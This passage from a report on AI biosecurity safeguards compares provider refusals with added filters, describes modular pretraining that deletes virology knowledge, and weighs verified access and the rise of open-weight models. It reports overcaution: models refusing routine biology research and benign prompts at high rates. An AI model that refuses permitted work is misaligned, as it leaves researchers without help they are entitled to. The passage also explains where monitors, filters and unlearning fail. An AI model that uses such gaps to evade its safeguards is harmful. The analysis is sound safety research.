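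Monitoring can also be too slow to stop a short answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for AI, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its most careful safety check separately from the reply to avoid delaying it. If the check flags a long answer, the service can cut it off partway through, but a one-letter answer is complete as soon as it arrives.

### Which filter did the work?

When a service has several controls, one can get the credit for another's work. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separated them by following each request through the AI provider's own refusals and then through an added filter. If the provider stops a share P of requests and the filter stops a share D of the rest, then:

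share stopped = P + (1 − P) × D

The filter can't reverse a provider's refusal. If a provider refuses a third of legitimate questions, at least a third will remain refused whatever filter is added afterwards.

The main test used 47 sets of matched prompts from *RefusalBench* (2026), which keeps the biological topic the same while varying the risk. Mahato sent them to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried three added filters with each. Selectivity is the share of dual-use prompts stopped minus the share of benign prompts stopped. Two of the six combinations met the criteria that Mahato had set in advance, and both used Opus:

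| Controls on Opus 4.5 | Dual-use prompts stopped | Benign prompts stopped | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own refusals | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| With a filter for surface features of the text | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| With Gemini as a filter | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 51.1 points |

The provider's refusals produced all of the benefit. Gemini made the result slightly worse, but only because Mahato's rules counted its malformed verdicts as blocks.

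The provider blocked every dual-use prompt before the added filters could act, so these results don't show that the filters are useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a better test because its provider's refusals had zero selectivity. The same two filters added only 6.4 and 2.1 points there, and these gains could be due to chance.

The two successful combinations intervened on at most 3.7% of ordinary biology research tasks, but on 45–49% of benign prompts that shared a topic with dangerous ones. Mahato then tested both on 104 new pairs of prompts, with a limit of 20% on interventions for benign prompts. Both exceeded the limit, at 30% and 40%. The provider's refusals alone stopped 92 of the 104 prompts labelled for refusal and 31 of the 104 benign ones.

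That trade can be worthwhile even when only a small share of requests is harmful, if the harm is severe, but it turns away many legitimate users. If one in 1,000 specialist requests is harmful and the provider stops requests at the rates in this second test, it would turn away about 340 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stopped.

Mahato also wanted to know what information remained in answers after a filter had edited them, but none of the AI judges was reliable enough to tell. When scoring several criteria together, they recognised the direction of a known edit at most 59% of the time, below the required 90%. Measuring how much help gets through is therefore much harder than counting blocked requests, and it is harder still when the reply is a single letter.

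### Removing the knowledge itself

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but then approved users lose the knowledge too, unless the developer trains a second model for them. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It confines each sensitive subject to a removable part of a single model:

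1. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model.
2. When the model trains on virology text, its general part and the virology module predict the next word together. The virology module always learns from the text, but the general part learns from it only some of the time (half, in the main experiment).
3. When the model trains on general text, the general part learns. Occasionally a random module joins in, so that the general part works well with or without it.
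4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module for most users and keeps it for approved ones.

With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues first tried this with a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories, treating four of the 48 story topics as if they were sensitive. In their results, a score of 0.77 means that a model predicted the text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. Low scores are better in the last two columns.

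| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched separate filtered models. The retraining column gives results after the researchers tried to restore a removed topic by retraining on a small sample of stories about it. Unlearning, which is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, almost completely failed this test. The removed topics still score well above zero because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories.

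Roland and colleagues then trained models of 800 million parameters on general text and code, plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again worked about as well as never training on that subject. In a further series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. However, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

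GRAM's advantage was clearest when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. Filtering then lets unlabelled virology text into the general part of the model. Removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues think a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

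All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would persist after later training to follow instructions. Some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with useful knowledge that no method can separate them.

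A model that lacks the relevant knowledge cannot use it to choose among answers, though this is an inference, not a result of these experiments. Removing the knowledge works the same way whether the model answers with a single letter or an essay. Every other control leaves the knowledge in the selector and tries to stop people from reaching it. In the earlier example of specialised questions with few plausible answers, the marginal uplift of 21.6 points came entirely from the restricted selector's extra knowledge. If removal reduced that knowledge to the public selector's level, the uplift would disappear.

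A selector without virology knowledge could still reject an explanation that contradicts itself, and one with web access could look up the missing fact. Removing the knowledge might also leave some ability to recognise a correct answer, because in the experiments with invented facts, later training destroyed recall much faster than recognition. GRAM's tests measured how well models predict text, so a developer would also need to test whether a model with a deleted module can still pick the right answer from a list.

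### Can verified access resolve the dilemma?

Wybitul argues that developers could sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a requirement for each, such as an identity check for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for high ones. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. If developers ask for verification only where they would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only gain, because anyone who declines gets the same refusal as before.

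Wybitul also estimates that a deliberately crude version, which demands verification for every question about pathogens, would affect 0.85% of all queries. The burden would fall unevenly, since most people never ask about pathogens, while a virologist may ask about them all day.

Some objections concern privacy and fairness, because verification links people's names to their questions and researchers in some countries can't get the certificates. Wybitul accepts both points and suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for people who face such barriers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise recommends matching access rules to a tool's risk while keeping access equitable. Existing schemes are narrower. For example, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

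A harder objection is that a certificate confirms someone's identity but can't show what they will do. Verification can deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, but that may not be enough for the most dangerous knowledge. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes 149 test prompts that models should answer only for verified researchers and 249 that they should refuse for everyone. Verified access can resolve the dilemma only for the first group.

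Wybitul's scheme would also need a change to cover selection, because it determines the category from the model's output. One proposed design would avoid this problem, though nobody has yet shown that it works. Sensitive knowledge would sit in separate modules, much as in GRAM, and the service would check the user's credentials whenever the model activated one. If the model needed its virology module to choose between two answers, that would trigger the check however short the reply was.

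### The burden on researchers and graders

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, mostly because of the providers' filters. Most refused routine tasks at least as often as tasks that concealed a biological hazard. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

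A control that stops people from using a model as a selector will often block graders too, because a lecturer who asks a model to compare students' answers sends the same kind of request. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for genetic sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of toxin sequences, but also 37.6% of benign ones.

The best counterargument is that such refusals are rare outside a few sensitive areas. SecureBio tested 52 models on 144 benign questions, some close to dangerous topics. Almost every model answered almost all of them, and the most cautious answered 75%. The two findings are compatible because SecureBio asked expert-written questions, while Wintermute and colleagues set longer research tasks, usually with data files and often with words such as "pathogen" that can trigger a filter.

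Developers can also reduce the burden after launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

Many graders don't need a restricted model. Chandak and colleagues' marking test suggests that a lecturer with an answer key could use even a very small public model, while someone who wants a model to choose among answers has no key. Access controls most burden graders of new research, because nobody has the answer yet.

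### How long does a restriction last?

In July 2026 SecureBio estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. A person who runs a downloaded model can use it as a selector without any provider's filters, identity checks or monitoring.

Researchers already turn to open-weight models when closed ones refuse. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method for preparing patient samples. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered it, and a molecular biologist graded each answer at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test used only one question and one grader, and the open models ran at maximum effort.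 At "high" effort, the setting used for Opus 5, Kimi K3 also scored 75%.

A restriction prevents less additional uplift as public selectors improve. If the public selector in the specialised example had the deciding fact 50% of the time instead of 10%, the restricted selector's advantage would fall from 21.6 points to 7.2.

Developers could delete sensitive modules before they release an open-weight model, as Roland and colleagues suggest. But their retraining test gave an attacker only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect partial recovery with much more text. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a similar concern about biological models whose developers left out virology data, because others can add the data back while it remains online.

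Supporters of restrictions can reply that a few months are valuable when defenders use them, as Project Glasswing was meant to allow. Each new restricted model also starts a new delay. The four-month estimate is for general capability, so it may not apply to a fact recorded only in an unpublished source, such as the order book in the church bell example.
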